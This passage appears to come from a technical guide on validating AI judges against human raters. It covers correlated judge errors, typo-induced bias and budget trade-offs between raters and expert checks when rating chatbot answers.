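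To decide whether an AI judge can replace human raters, a developer can use the procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), which needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 outputs. The developer leaves out one rater and checks, for each output, whether the AI or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters. The developer then tests statistically whether the AI did at least as well as the rater, after an allowance for the AI's lower cost. This is repeated for each rater, and the AI passes if it succeeds against at least half of them. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with at least one prompting method.

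Passing the test means that the AI agrees with the group about as well as a typical member does. Suppose each of three people has an 80% chance of wrongly approving a fluent, dangerous answer. One AI judge always approves such answers, and another correctly rejects them every time. When one person is left out, the first judge has a 99% chance of matching the remaining two at least as well as that person does, and the second has only a 49% chance. The test therefore favours the AI judge that makes the same error as most of the people. Calderon and colleagues also describe a version that compares the judge with a single expert, which makes more sense when most raters may be wrong.

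A panel of AI judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time on one set of test pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to only 1.41 independent ones. They also made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

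Combining six leading models with five weaker open ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83, because the two groups tended to fail on different pairs. But the larger panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, less than the 93.3% the three leading judges achieved alone. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel did better, 71.3% against 68.0%. Asking for more careful reasoning may not help either. When Kohli told the nine judges to reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

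Some causes of common error are trivial. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos, slang and missing punctuation to AI answers and asked four AI judges whether each answer supported a stereotyped choice between two people. At realistic levels, typos changed between 1.2% and 10.7% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Most changes went from "neutral" to taking a side, by as much as 120 to 1. Because random typos caused errors mostly in one direction, averaging over more messy text, or more judges of this kind, would leave the bias in place. The judges that changed fewer verdicts also showed less imbalance.

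### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has $6,000 to rate 1,000 chatbot answers on a ten-point scale. A rating costs $1, an expert check costs $30, and rewriting and piloting the criteria would cost $1,000. The audit found variances of 0.36 for level noise, 1.44 for pattern noise and 0.64 for occasion noise. A known-answer test found that the raters score answers 0.6 points too high on average, and that the output-specific shared error has a variance of 0.64.

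Assume that the new criteria would halve the pattern variance and leave everything else alone, and that experts share no error but have a noise variance of 0.5. The developer would send a random sample of answers to the experts, average the gap between their scores and the panel's, and subtract it from every rating. With different raters for each answer, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Squared error for a typical answer | Squared error of the average over all answers |
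|---|---|---|
| Six raters per answer | 1.41 | 0.36 |
| Clearer criteria, five raters | 1.34 | 0.36 |
| Five raters, 33 expert checks | 1.18 | 0.05 |
| Clearer criteria, four raters, 33 expert checks | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| Three raters, 100 expert checks | 1.47 | 0.02 |

For six raters, the first figure is 0.6² + 0.64 + 2.44/6 = 1.41. With three raters and 100 checks, the correction removes the average bias but adds 0.02 for its own uncertainty, so the sum is 0.64 + 2.44/3 + 0.02 = 1.47.

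If the developer wants accurate scores for individual answers, a mixture of all three remedies is best. If the developer wants to estimate the chatbot's average score, only the expert checks help much, because averaging over 1,000 answers already removes nearly all the noise. In a comparison between two chatbots, the bias might cancel, but only if the raters overrate both equally. The developer would have to check a sample of answers from each to find out.

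None of these plans reduces the output-specific shared error of 0.64, so it helps to know which answers it affects most. Suppose the raters overrate 100 answers about drugs by three points each and the other 900 by a third of a point. That gives the same average bias of 0.6 and the same variance of 0.64. The developer could then keep three raters per answer and spend the other $3,000 on having an expert score every drug answer. Using the expert scores for those 100 answers and the panel's scores for the rest would reduce the squared error for a typical answer to 0.88, which is lower than under any plan in the table. The squared error of the average would be 0.09, because the smaller bias in the other 900 would remain. If the raters overrate all the drug answers by about the same amount, the developer could spend even less by using a small sample to estimate a separate correction for them.
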